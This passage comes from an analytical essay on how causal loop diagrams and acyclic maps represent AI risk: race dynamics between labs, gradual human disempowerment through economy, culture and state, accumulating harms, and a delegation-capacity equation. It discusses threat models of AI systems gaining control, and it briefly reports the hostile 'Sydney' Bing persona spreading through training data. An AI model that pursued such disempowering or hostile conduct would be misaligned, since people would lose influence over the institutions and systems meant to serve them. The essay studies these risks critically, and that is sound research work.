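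The balancing loops also have different effects. A chip shortage slows everyone, including the leader, but doesn't necessarily narrow the leader's advantage. Diffusion and cheap alternatives do more to keep rivals close. McCreary thinks diffusion is weakening, so the prediction of continued competition is less secure than readers might infer from seeing that four of the eight loops are balancing.

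The forces that stop one company from winning in McCreary's diagram are much the same as those that keep the race going in the AI Safety Camp model, so the two diagrams conflict less than they first appear to. If rivals can always catch up, no leader can slow down to test its systems without risking its lead. In MTAIR's terms, McCreary's balancing loops make a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but they don't prevent the catastrophes that can happen without one.

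The two differ on what could slow AI down. In the camp's core loops, the limits on capability growth are political. In McCreary's diagram, they are shortages, measurement problems and customers' budgets, and no government or public appears. Strong physical and technical limits might give regulation more time to work, but there is less reason to count on that time if McCreary is right that money can ease them.

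### Race loops in the academic literature

Peer-reviewed causal loop diagrams of the AI race are rare. Academic work more often uses game theory, as in *To regulate or not*, whose basic model assumes that every developer competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes that assumption by placing developers in a network, and examines how the pattern of connections affects their safety choices and when regulators need to act. Game theory is useful for working out what each player has reason to do, but a loop diagram can also include factors nobody chooses, such as public distrust.

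Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, draws such a diagram. The paper first appeared as a preprint and was published in *AI & Society* in 2025. It builds on a 2019 Lawfare article in which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in the chain leading to a harm. If a drone attacks the wrong target, for example, that might count as an accident, but the structural question is why an air force deployed the drone before anyone had tested it properly.

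Kilian divides structural risks into three categories. In the first, social conditions come before the dangerous use of AI, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. In the second, the technology comes first and changes society, as recommendation algorithms on social media may have done by pushing people towards extreme content. The third is harmful feedback loops, in which social conditions and the technology keep making each other worse. Kilian admits that it is hard to tell which came first, and gives feedback its own category because it can escalate a danger the most.

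In Kilian's framework, the forces driving these risks are trust, power and incentives. Kilian traces each from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. Distrust between two states, for instance, may lead one of them to put untested AI into its defences, which gives the other a reason to do the same. Kilian cites unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War as a precedent. All sides had considered the tactic unthinkable, but once one side used it, the others followed.

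A more recent example shows how a restraint can intensify a race. China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which increased distrust in the West. The United States then restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. According to Kilian, this created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own. A diagram that showed the restrictions only as slowing Chinese AI would omit these effects and overstate how much the restrictions slowed the race.

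Kilian's causal loop diagram links these social forces to accidents and misuse. Race dynamics raise the chance of conflict, for example, and disinformation lowers trust in what people read and hear. The diagram's two labelled loops, one for the information ecosystem and one for unequal power, are both reinforcing. Dashed lines lead to more immediate dangers, including misaligned AI and AI agents that copy themselves and adapt.

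Kilian's diagram, presented as an example, has no labelled balancing loop. The text does discuss regulators, ethics boards and legislatures, which could all provide balancing loops, but Kilian argues that they often lack technical knowledge, act slowly and can be bypassed in an emergency. That may well be right, but weak checks are still different from none, and someone who saw only the diagram could not tell how much stronger the existing ones would have to be. Reinforcing loops can also be helpful, as when trust leads to restraint and restraint to more trust. Kilian acknowledges this, describing loops that are virtuous in good times and vicious in a crisis.

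Kilian proposes a structural risk index to show which way things are moving. It has four parts: how fast AI spreads, how deeply businesses and armed forces integrate it, how policy responds, and how dependent people and organisations become on it. Researchers would put each measure on a common scale, perhaps 1 to 10, and use the results to set up simulations of many interacting companies, states and individuals. The index could give the loops some much-needed data, but a single total could hide the most important differences between countries. If higher scores mean more risk, a country that relies heavily on AI but governs it well might score 8 for spread, integration and dependence and 2 for policy. Its average would be 6.5, the same as that of a country that relies on AI less but governs it badly, scoring 6 for those three measures and 8 for policy.

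Another difficulty is that the idea of structural risk is so broad. Almost any AI accident has economic or political causes, and Kilian cites researchers who consider most AI risks structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that reserving the term for risks where structural causes are especially important creates a category with vague boundaries. The term is probably more useful as a reminder to look for earlier causes than for counting one type of risk.

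### Untested numbers, smoothed shocks and chosen loops

Petillo and colleagues have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the model's inputs across reasonable ranges to see which results hold. They call it the natural next step and say they lacked the time and suitable tools. Until someone does it, the claim that transparency and speed of response have some of the highest leverage is a reasonable hypothesis based on the diagram's structure.

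In the capacity-and-limiter equations, a small change in one parameter can change the long-run result. With *a* at 0.2, capacity eventually grows without limit if *b* is 0.19 but levels off at 21 if *b* is 0.21. At time 20, however, the two capacities are still close, at 5.4 and 4.6. Nobody can measure how quickly public concern becomes regulation to within a few per cent, so an analyst watching the early part of the curve might be unable to tell which outcome would follow.

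The team replies that the main value of its modelling is the work of making causes explicit, not the forecast. It says it belongs to a different school from modellers who build a diagram in order to simulate it. It uses the simulation mainly to check for consistency, and reconsiders the logic behind any output that seems implausible. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise recommends mapping AI's feedback loops to find points where small interventions have large effects, without trying to predict everything.

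This is a fair defence of the diagram, but it weakens any argument that relies on the curves. If the modellers adjust the logic until the results look plausible, plausible results are no evidence that the logic is right. They might also remove a surprising but correct result. The team has a better answer to the common complaint that such models make vague ideas look precise. It found that defining every term exposed assumptions nobody had noticed and made it more aware of what it did not know. However, the people who build the model get most of that benefit, since someone who only moves the sliders sees a smooth line and not the assumptions behind it.

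That smoothness comes partly from replacing individual incidents with an "incident rate", which *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* compares to an expected value. In reality, public anger about AI often follows a few dramatic events that arrive without warning. The paper acknowledges that the rate is somewhat artificial, and explains that putting everything on a scale from 0 to 1 requires continuous variables.

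Averaging incidents over time could change a simulation's result. Suppose a serious incident happens every two years and raises public grievance from almost 0 to 0.6. Grievance then halves every three months, and a legislature acts only while it is above 0.5. In a simulation with separate incidents, a law can pass for about 24 days after each one. A smoothed simulation would instead hold grievance near its average of about 0.11, so no law would ever pass. Campaigners who relied on the smoothed simulation might give up, even though their best plan would be to have a bill ready for the next incident.

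Other models keep more of the sudden changes. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how public trust affects the intensity of controversies about the use of AI in government, and how those controversies affect trust in turn. It adapts the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The paper concludes, among other things, that a system with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. A similar method might suit the camp's model, since one AI scandal often leads journalists to look for others.

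The people who chose the loops did so for a project whose description in the AI Safety Camp announcement promised "strategy-relevant insights for PauseAI and allied movements". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. One of the camp's organisers writes in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* that he accepts projects that aim to help pause or stop AI, although the camp also runs many technical projects with no such purpose.

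That aim seems to have affected the contents. As the team describes them, none of the four groups of core loops shows useful AI products making the public like AI more and support a pause less. In the model, opposition to regulation comes from vested interests. A critic could reasonably object that many voters might oppose a pause because they like what AI does for them. The team did include one fact that is awkward for its own side. Safety researchers in the model benefit from having more capable AI to study, and a pause would slow that benefit too.

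The team had begun to answer this charge before the project started, in the same announcement, which says that the model would not assume a pause treaty was the best intervention and would use it only as a focal point for reasoning about what global coordination would require. Modelling textbooks support this approach. *Closing the Loop* explains that modellers should include only the parts of a system that bear on a particular problem, because without a problem they would have no rational basis for leaving anything out. By that standard, the model is a legitimate attempt to find out what might make a pause possible. But it can't settle whether a pause would be a good idea, because that also depends on the benefits people would give up and the chance that less careful developers would carry on in secret.

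Critics can also use the published model to test their objections. Petillo and colleagues invite people to change the inputs, question the loops and contribute improvements. An opponent of a pause could add the missing loop from popular products to public support, then see how strong it has to be before regulation no longer catches up with AI.

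## Diagrams of gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm

People could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural institutions need people who believe their ideas and pass them on. If AI supplied the work, the revenue and the audience, these institutions could keep running with much less reason to give people what they want.

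Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They emphasize the influence people have on institutions without intending it more than deliberate influence such as voting, striking or boycotting. For example, shops stock coffee because people want it, and those people can pay because someone needs their work. Nobody has seen a modern economy that didn't need human work, so it is easy to overlook how much people's influence depends on that need.

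The argument applies even if AI systems do what they are told. A bank's AI could make exactly the loans the bank wanted, and a ministry's AI could draft exactly the rules the minister asked for, while ordinary people's influence over both institutions declined. In MTAIR's slow-rolling catastrophe, by contrast, the AI systems pursue the wrong goals. I think the argument is useful mainly because it describes a way to fail that would remain even if engineers solved the technical problem of alignment.

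### Economy, culture and the state

The two figures in Kulveit and colleagues' paper are a curve of future wages and a diagram of how the economy, culture and states influence one another. The paper describes the feedback inside each system only in prose, so the chains below transcribe that prose, with plus and minus signs as in a causal loop diagram.

| Where | Loop (transcribed from prose) | Kind |
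|---|---|---|
| Economy | Expected use of AI →(−) investment in human skills →(−) actual use of AI →(+) expected use of AI | Reinforcing |
| Economy and politics | AI companies' wealth →(+) their influence on policy and opinion →(+) replacement of people by AI →(+) AI companies' wealth | Reinforcing |
| Culture | AI-made content →(+) such content in training data →(+) AI's tendency to produce more of it →(+) AI-made content | Reinforcing |
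| Culture | Spread of a harmful idea →(−) strength of the community that holds it →(+) spread of the idea | Balancing, but AI weakens it |
| State | Harm by the government →(+) risk of revolt or refused orders →(−) harm by the government | Balancing, but AI weakens it |

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Several pressures could change that. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying a program takes almost no time. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, but not for software. And if students avoid professions they expect AI to take over, employers will have fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to use AI.

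Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. If their total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share would fall by 90%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Chin's flowchart covers absolute but not relative disempowerment, which would be harder to notice if people were prospering.

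The wage curve gives another reason people might not notice. It comes from a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like this, years of rising pay would be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that compete to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such an ideology going even without healthy human followers.

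Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This shows how the loop could start, but it's weak evidence that culture can function without people, because human users and journalists did much of the spreading. Companies also began adjusting their models to prevent the behaviour, which is a balancing loop.

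Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that risk. AI could also help write and interpret laws that become too complicated for citizens to use without more AI. Elections might continue, with politicians choosing among options they could not evaluate themselves.

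### The tax loop

The link between taxes and representation is the most concrete part of the argument. It is also only described, and can be transcribed as follows:

AI's share of work →(−) citizens' share of tax revenue →(+) the government's need for productive citizens →(+) its reasons to represent and invest in them →(−) AI's share of work

The chain has two minus signs, so the loop is reinforcing. It begins when AI does work that people used to do, and profits replace wages. Governments then collect more tax from AI companies and less from workers. Their income no longer depends on having healthy, educated citizens who are willing to cooperate, so they lose less by ignoring those citizens. The last link, which Kulveit and colleagues only hint at, is that a government with less reason to train and protect workers would probably leave more work to AI.

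An invented budget shows how the incentive changes. A government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from citizens. A school programme that costs 10 and makes citizens 20 per cent more productive brings in another 16, so it pays for itself. Later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises 150, of which only 15 comes from citizens. The same programme now brings in 3 and loses 7. The government can afford the schools more easily, but it no longer has a financial reason to run them. It also has less to fear from a general strike. A strike that halved citizens' output would have cut its revenue by 40 per cent before, and would now cut it by 5 per cent.

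Kulveit and colleagues cite history to support the tax loop. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments' reliance on their citizens helped make institutions more responsive. Governments that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, can more easily ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the military. But Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. Politicians also court pensioners, who vote in large numbers but often pay little tax. The tax loop is therefore better at explaining why a government could get away with weakening elections than why it would want to.

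The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. In the short run this is a balancing loop, because greater job losses lead to larger payments, which reduce hardship. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it shifts the burden from the economy to the state:

Payments from the state →(+) citizens' dependence on the state →(−) citizens' power over the state

People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. Redistribution still wouldn't be a mistake, since people without wages would need money whatever the effect on their political influence. But the design of the payments would matter, because a government could more easily withhold a monthly allowance from its critics than confiscate shares that every citizen already owned.

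### Links that can carry harm or correction

Kulveit and colleagues' second figure shows how the economy, culture and states affect one another, and an appendix explains six links between them. The economy shapes culture through advertising and media ownership, and shapes states through lobbying. States shape the economy through property law and regulation, and shape culture through schools and censorship. Culture shapes states through public opinion, and shapes the economy through what people want to buy and which jobs they respect. The links form loops, but no link could be marked with a single plus or minus sign, because each can help or harm people.

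Kulveit and colleagues argue that such links, which people usually think of as checks and balances, can also spread harm. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades. The example also supports the usual view, because medical research and public campaigns eventually changed attitudes to smoking, and many governments then taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising. This correction came late, after many people had died.

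The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Doctors, voters and legislators could act against tobacco because cigarette companies had not replaced any of them. If AI weakened workers, voters and officials at different times, those who still had influence could help the others, but if it weakened them all at once, there might be nobody left with enough power to start the correction.

### Two maps of accumulating harm

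Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask how the AI of 2022 might make other disasters more likely. They borrow Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to handle but would not destroy humanity's future by itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to build or use more destructive weapons.

In their graph, near-term AI is on the left and the sources of existential risk are on the right. Between them are AI's effects on cybersecurity, on social media and on three relationships: between states, between states and corporations, and between states and citizens. A central box holds two general risk factors, diverted resources and poor political decisions. Most edges have a colour showing the mechanism:

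- An AI arms race leads from tensions between states to unsafe AI development and diverted resources.
- Great-power war leads from the same tensions to nuclear and biological risk.
- Malicious use leads from AI directly to biological risk and to disinformation on social media.
- Carbon emissions lead from training AI to environmental risk.
- Surveillance leads from relations between states and citizens to lasting repression.
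- Lobbying and regulation lead from relations between states and corporations to poor political decisions.
- Changes in collective behaviour lead from social media to poor political decisions, pandemics and climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic illustrates the last of these. Vaccination and quarantine work better when people trust official advice, so even without superintelligence, an algorithm that promotes false claims could make a future, deadlier virus harder to control.

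All the edges that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe lead from AI towards disaster. None of them represents the vicious cycle described in the text, in which polarisation helps misinformation to spread and disinformation campaigns exploit the resulting divisions. The graph also cannot show accumulation. It shows that social media affects pandemics, but not whether ten years of misinformation would be worse than one.

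Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effect on relations between states as especially important, because it bears on five of their six sources of risk. They call such conclusions "speculative at best", and their caution is justified because the number of edges from a factor doesn't show how much risk it adds. For example, increasing a single 5 per cent risk by a fifth adds one percentage point, while increasing five separate risks of 0.1 per cent each by a fifth adds only a tenth of a point in total.

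Kasirzadeh addresses accumulation more directly, in three figures. The first plots how risk escalates over time, on a time axis without units. A decisive catastrophe appears as a sudden event, while the accumulative line climbs in a zigzag whose dips represent partial recoveries. The other two figures are networks. In the decisive one, the influence of a single superintelligence spreads through many connected subsystems. In the accumulative one, several clusters of problems, each involving different AI systems, together produce crises.

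The clusters come from "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, and financial markets crash. Disinformation has left people too distrustful to cooperate, so riots spread and regional conflicts become larger wars. Society can't recover from the attack, though it might have survived if it had been healthier beforehand.

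Kasirzadeh's text also describes a loop without drawing it, which can be written as surveillance →(+) public resistance →(+) surveillance. The loop is reinforcing because governments respond to protest by watching people more closely. If voters in a democracy removed such a government, the second sign would be a minus and the loop would be balancing. The sign depends on who has power, so a diagram for one country may be wrong for another.

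The claim that AI-related harms accumulate is incomplete without an estimate of how fast people repair them. In a hypothetical example, a society starts with 100 units of resilience and collapses if a major shock strikes when it has 40 or fewer. Each year, AI-related harms remove 8 units and repairs restore 5. After 20 years, the society would collapse from a shock it could have survived earlier. If repairs restored 8 units a year, its resilience would stay at 100. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to set thresholds, and suggests using system dynamics to study when balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage.

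One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is fair evidence that harm can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent. Close connections also helped researchers share data and manufacturers distribute vaccines, and the world economy recovered. To show that a collapse would be irreversible, the map would need to include a reason why nobody could rebuild.

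### Sahoo's chain from attention to lost capacity

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a causal chain through which distracted governments might fail to repair the damage. AI-run information systems promote whatever attracts attention, so officials rush from one visible crisis to the next and neglect slower dangers. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so officials hand more decisions to AI. With less practice, people lose the expertise to question those decisions, which makes further delegation seem sensible. Eventually AI systems govern by values that people chose decades earlier and can no longer change.

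Sahoo draws the pathway and also puts its central loop into equations. The loop runs: delegation to AI →(−) human capacity to decide →(−) delegation to AI. Let *C* be that capacity and *D* the share of decisions delegated. In years when people don't use their capacity, it changes as follows:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

Here *δ* is the rate of loss from delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent a year, and *α* is the loss from disuse, set at 9 per cent. If institutions delegate everything, they lose 17 per cent of their remaining capacity each year and have about 3.5 per cent of the original left after 18 years. Sahoo's central estimate is that the loss also becomes irreversible at 18 years. Lower rates of loss delay that point to 40 or 50 years, and higher rates bring it forward to 8 to 12 years. Sahoo finds that formal ways to contest AI decisions postpone the outcome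 but don't prevent it, and treats the unchanged endpoint as a sign of robustness.

However, the equation assumes that people can keep or lose skills but never regain them or learn new ones, so any steady amount of delegation eventually reduces capacity to almost nothing. Changing the rates does not test that assumption. If training restored 5 per cent of the missing capacity each year, the same 17 per cent loss would leave institutions with about 23 per cent of their original capacity in the long run. That would still be a serious decline, but whether it was irreversible would depend on the threshold, whose location Sahoo lists as an open question. One of the paper's graphs shows capacity recovering after far-reaching reforms, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

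The historical test is weak too. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the federal budget is trillions of dollars. Even if the dollar figures are correct, a fall in spending does not show that officials lost the ability to plan.

The chain is still a useful hypothesis, because skills fade without practice and urgent problems crowd out important ones. It also suggests unusual remedies. Sahoo wants protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate over certain important decisions themselves, even if AI could decide faster. A government might treat these decisions as training exercises, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Decisions would take longer, and rivals that skipped the exercises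 might gain an advantage.

### Would people fight back?

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. use only reinforcing feedback and treat people as passive onlookers. History gives reasons to expect conflict. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, striking Hollywood writers demanded limits on the use of AI. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. The missing loop would be: job losses →(+) organised resistance →(+) limits on AI →(−) job losses.

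That loop is balancing, but it might produce another conflict. The paper describes a scenario in which a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including the employees and suppliers of AI companies, opposes people whom AI has pushed aside. Resistance could also begin long before machines could replace everyone, because people might respond to the AI future they expect, just as bank customers can cause a collapse merely by expecting one. The paper calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". If the paper is right, widespread belief in a forecast of gradual disempowerment could help prevent it from coming true.

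Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections and revolts at length, though they argue that AI would weaken them, and Kasirzadeh's zigzag line allows for partial recoveries. The charge that the maps have only reinforcing feedback therefore goes too far. A better criticism is that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh says how strong these checks are or how quickly they would fail. An automated police force might suppress a revolt, but the revolt could come before the police were automated. The Luddites give little reassurance, since Kulveit and colleagues concede that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

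The paper also objects to the idea of a single global process. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, might absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's government could control the spread of AI more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues answer that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. How convincing this is depends on how much those countries would lose economically, which neither side estimates.

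Economists have a different reason for doubt, the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, people could still find work as long as AI was scarce and more valuable elsewhere. If an AI system can earn 100 an hour designing chips, nobody will use it to clean offices when a person will do the job for 20. But if computing became so plentiful that an equally good AI cleaner cost 1 an hour, people would struggle to earn more than that. Comparative advantage can therefore preserve jobs at wages too low to live on. Korinek and another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, have likewise considered a future in which competition from AI makes basic necessities unaffordable.

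People could also live on investments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would keep them in control. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who gives the example of the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, owning shares in today's companies might not give people much influence over later ones. But the aristocrats lost to other people, so the example shows more clearly that wealth can pass from one group of people to another than that humans could lose it altogether.

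Another objection is to Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. There are also signs that people's capacity to take part was declining for other reasons. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of US adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19 to 28 per cent.

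Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI could make institutions serve people worse even if they don't serve people well now. They define alignment as a matter of degree and say they aren't calling existing institutions just. That answers the objection to their basic argument, but one of their remedies, stronger voting systems, would help less if elites already decided most questions. A lower starting point would also leave less time. In Sahoo's equation, at the 17 per cent rate, a country that began with half as much capacity would reach any given threshold almost four years sooner.

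### Thresholds, dates and winners

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure the share of GDP that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation is becoming. These measures would help to test the loops, but nobody knows which values should cause alarm. Computers already execute many financial trades, and people have long struggled to understand tax law. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open questions.

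They give no timetable of their own, but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The arrows would have the same signs whether the loop took ten years or a century, but ten years would leave time for only two or three national elections in many countries, while a century would give several generations a chance to respond.

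Both gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm also need a clearer account of who gains. Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat humanity as one group that loses influence to AI-run systems. They note that much of the existing debate is about power passing to a few people, and they want to draw attention to the possibility that it passes to AI instead. The tax loop fits either outcome. If ministers and company owners still command the machines, citizens have lost power to other people, who can be named, opposed and perhaps removed. If nobody commands the machines, removing the ministers and owners would change very little. The two cases call for different remedies, but a node labelled "human influence" doesn't show which one applies.

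## Does a map of AI risk need loops?

In both the tax loop and the AI race, effects feed back into their causes. Fault trees can't show this feedback, and influence diagrams don't allow it. People who draw acyclic maps accept that limit because it lets them calculate probabilities that are guaranteed to be consistent. Those who draw loops object that a map without feedback leaves out what makes the danger grow.

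On an acyclic map, an analyst can start with the nodes that have no incoming arrows and work forward, giving each node a probability that depends only on earlier nodes. Multiplying these gives a probability for each combination of events, and the probabilities of all the combinations always add up to 1. Richardson, Spirtes and Glymour write in *A Note on Cyclic Graphs and Dynamical Feedback Systems* (1997) that researchers wanted acyclic graphs largely because of this link between causal hypotheses and the probabilities they allow.

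Chains also make weak steps easier to spot. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out a sequence from a hazardous use of AI to an existential outcome and argue that each arrow needs its own evidence. They call the sequence illustrative and accept that some steps may happen together.

A loop can make the probabilities inconsistent. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to cut testing, and each copies the other. They could both cut it, or neither could. Now suppose that each laboratory occasionally, at random, does the opposite of the other instead. If only the first deviates, it must differ from the second while the second matches it, which is impossible. The loop is therefore consistent only if the laboratories always deviate together, so their deviations can't be independent. *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables* (Poole and Crowley, 2013)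 shows that this problem is general and describes an alternative that uses the probabilities at which such a process eventually settles, which leaves out how a race develops before then.

The case for loops is easiest to see in medicine. In *Feedback loops and circular causality*, Argolo (2026) gives the example of blood glucose. When glucose rises, the body releases insulin, which brings it back down and so keeps it steady. Type 1 diabetes breaks that loop, and patients build a replacement with a glucose meter and injections. A chain with one first cause would describe both the illness and the treatment poorly. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) similarly uses a loop diagram to explain why governments' shift from safety to speed is hard to reverse despite public demand for restraint.

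### Two laboratories, drawn three ways

In an invented example, two laboratories each test their AI models for 12 weeks before release. Each laboratory then tests each new model for two weeks less than its rival tested its previous one, but never for less than two weeks. The table shows what happens without intervention and under two possible remedies.

| Release | No intervention (A, B) | A tests for 12 weeks once, at release 2 (A, B) | A must always test for at least 8 weeks (A, B) |
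|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 12, 8 | 8, 8 |
| 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 10 | 8, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 6 | 8, 6 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 8, 6 |
| 7 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8, 6 |

As a causal loop diagram, the example needs only two nodes:

A's testing time →(+) B's testing time →(+) A's testing time

The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A reader can see at once that each laboratory reacts to the other and that a change at either one will come back to it. Without intervention, neither laboratory gets ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same result in a race to the bottom, where every company invests less in safety than it would like and the companies' relative positions hardly change. The drawing doesn't show the starting point, the floor or the size of each cut.

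A map with a single node, "race: yes or no", loses much more. Suppose that every two weeks of testing halve the chance of missing a serious fault. The chance is then about 3 per cent for the first release, which gets ten weeks of testing, and 50 per cent for the fifth, which gets two. An analyst has to choose one figure for "race: yes", and the average over the five releases, 19 per cent, is far too high for the first and far too low for the fifth. The map also leaves out remedies that don't end the race. In the table, a rule that binds only A raises B's final testing time from two weeks to six, even though B still undercuts A.

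The third option is to draw a separate copy of each variable for each release. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that acyclic diagrams can represent feedback this way because each node stands for a variable at a particular time. A's testing time at release 0 affects B's at release 1, which affects A's at release 2, and so on. Every arrow points forward in time, so no path returns to its starting node.

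The dated copies reproduce everything in the table. They show that if A holds back once, testing reaches the two-week floor two releases later, while a permanent minimum stops it from falling that far. They also allow consistent probabilities. If each laboratory undercuts its rival 80 per cent of the time and otherwise matches it, A has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of testing for only two weeks at release 5.

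Replacing the loop with copies makes the diagram larger. Six copies for each laboratory make 12 nodes and ten arrows, compared with two of each in the loop. Weekly copies for two years would make more than 200 nodes. The modeller must also estimate more probabilities. With six possible testing times, it takes 30 probabilities to describe how each laboratory reacts to one rival, or 180 if it watches two. The modeller can reuse these for every release, but only if the laboratories don't change their behaviour.

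The time step can also cause errors. Motzek and Möller (2017), in *Indirect Causes in Dynamic Bayesian Networks Revisited*, argue that modellers who use dated copies are forced into extremely fine time steps, and that networks can give spurious results unless their builders allow for indirect influences. If the laboratories released a model every three months, their testing times would reach the floor in 15 months, but a modeller who used yearly copies and kept the two-week rule would get five years. Adding arrows in both directions within the same year would correct the speed but bring back the loop.

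A loop and a set of dated copies can therefore describe the same process. The more serious disagreement is about maps such as MTAIR's, in which later events can't affect the race.

### Evidence, causes and predictions

Some of the dispute over loops comes from reading arrows of inference as causal arrows. The arrows on MTAIR's map usually show inference. Argolo, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes the difference between the two kinds of arrow as the difference between seeing and doing.

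A regulator who mistakes one for the other can choose a useless rule. Suppose developers thoroughly test half of all AI models. A serious fault remains in 2 per cent of those models and in 20 per cent of the rest, or 11 per cent overall. Developers publish detailed safety reports for 80 per cent of the thoroughly tested models and 20 per cent of the others. When an analyst sees a detailed report, the chance that the model was thoroughly tested rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance of a fault falls from 11 to 5.6 per cent. An arrow from reports to risk would be correct on a map of inference.

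But if the regulator required detailed reports for every model, developers might write more reports without doing more testing. Half the models would still lack thorough testing, and the risk would stay at 11 per cent. The reports would also become useless as evidence, because every model would have one. The rule could still work if writing a report made developers do more testing, but that causal claim would need its own evidence.

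The same distinction means that an acyclic map of inference is compatible with feedback in the world. Its arrows show the order in which someone makes estimates, which can run in one direction even when causes form loops. The arrows of a causal loop diagram don't prove causation. *Long drives and red tape*, a paper on rural veterans' access to health care, describes them as the beliefs of the people who made the diagram, not the results of formal causal inference.

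A reinforcing loop also doesn't mean that growth or decline will continue. The two laboratories stop cutting their testing times at two weeks, although both arrows are still there. If each tested for two weeks longer than its rival had tested its last model, the arrows would have the same signs but testing times would rise. If a loop is weak, the decline can stop even without a floor. For example, if each laboratory tested for one week plus half its rival's last testing time, testing times would go from 12 weeks to 7, 4.5 and 3.25, and then level off towards 2. Saeed (2021), a professor of system dynamics, criticises people who draw complex feedback maps and infer how a system will behave without knowing what its behaviour depends on.

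A measured trend can mislead in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They warn that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed. Even a gap that isn't growing might already be unsafe.

### Accidents as failures of control

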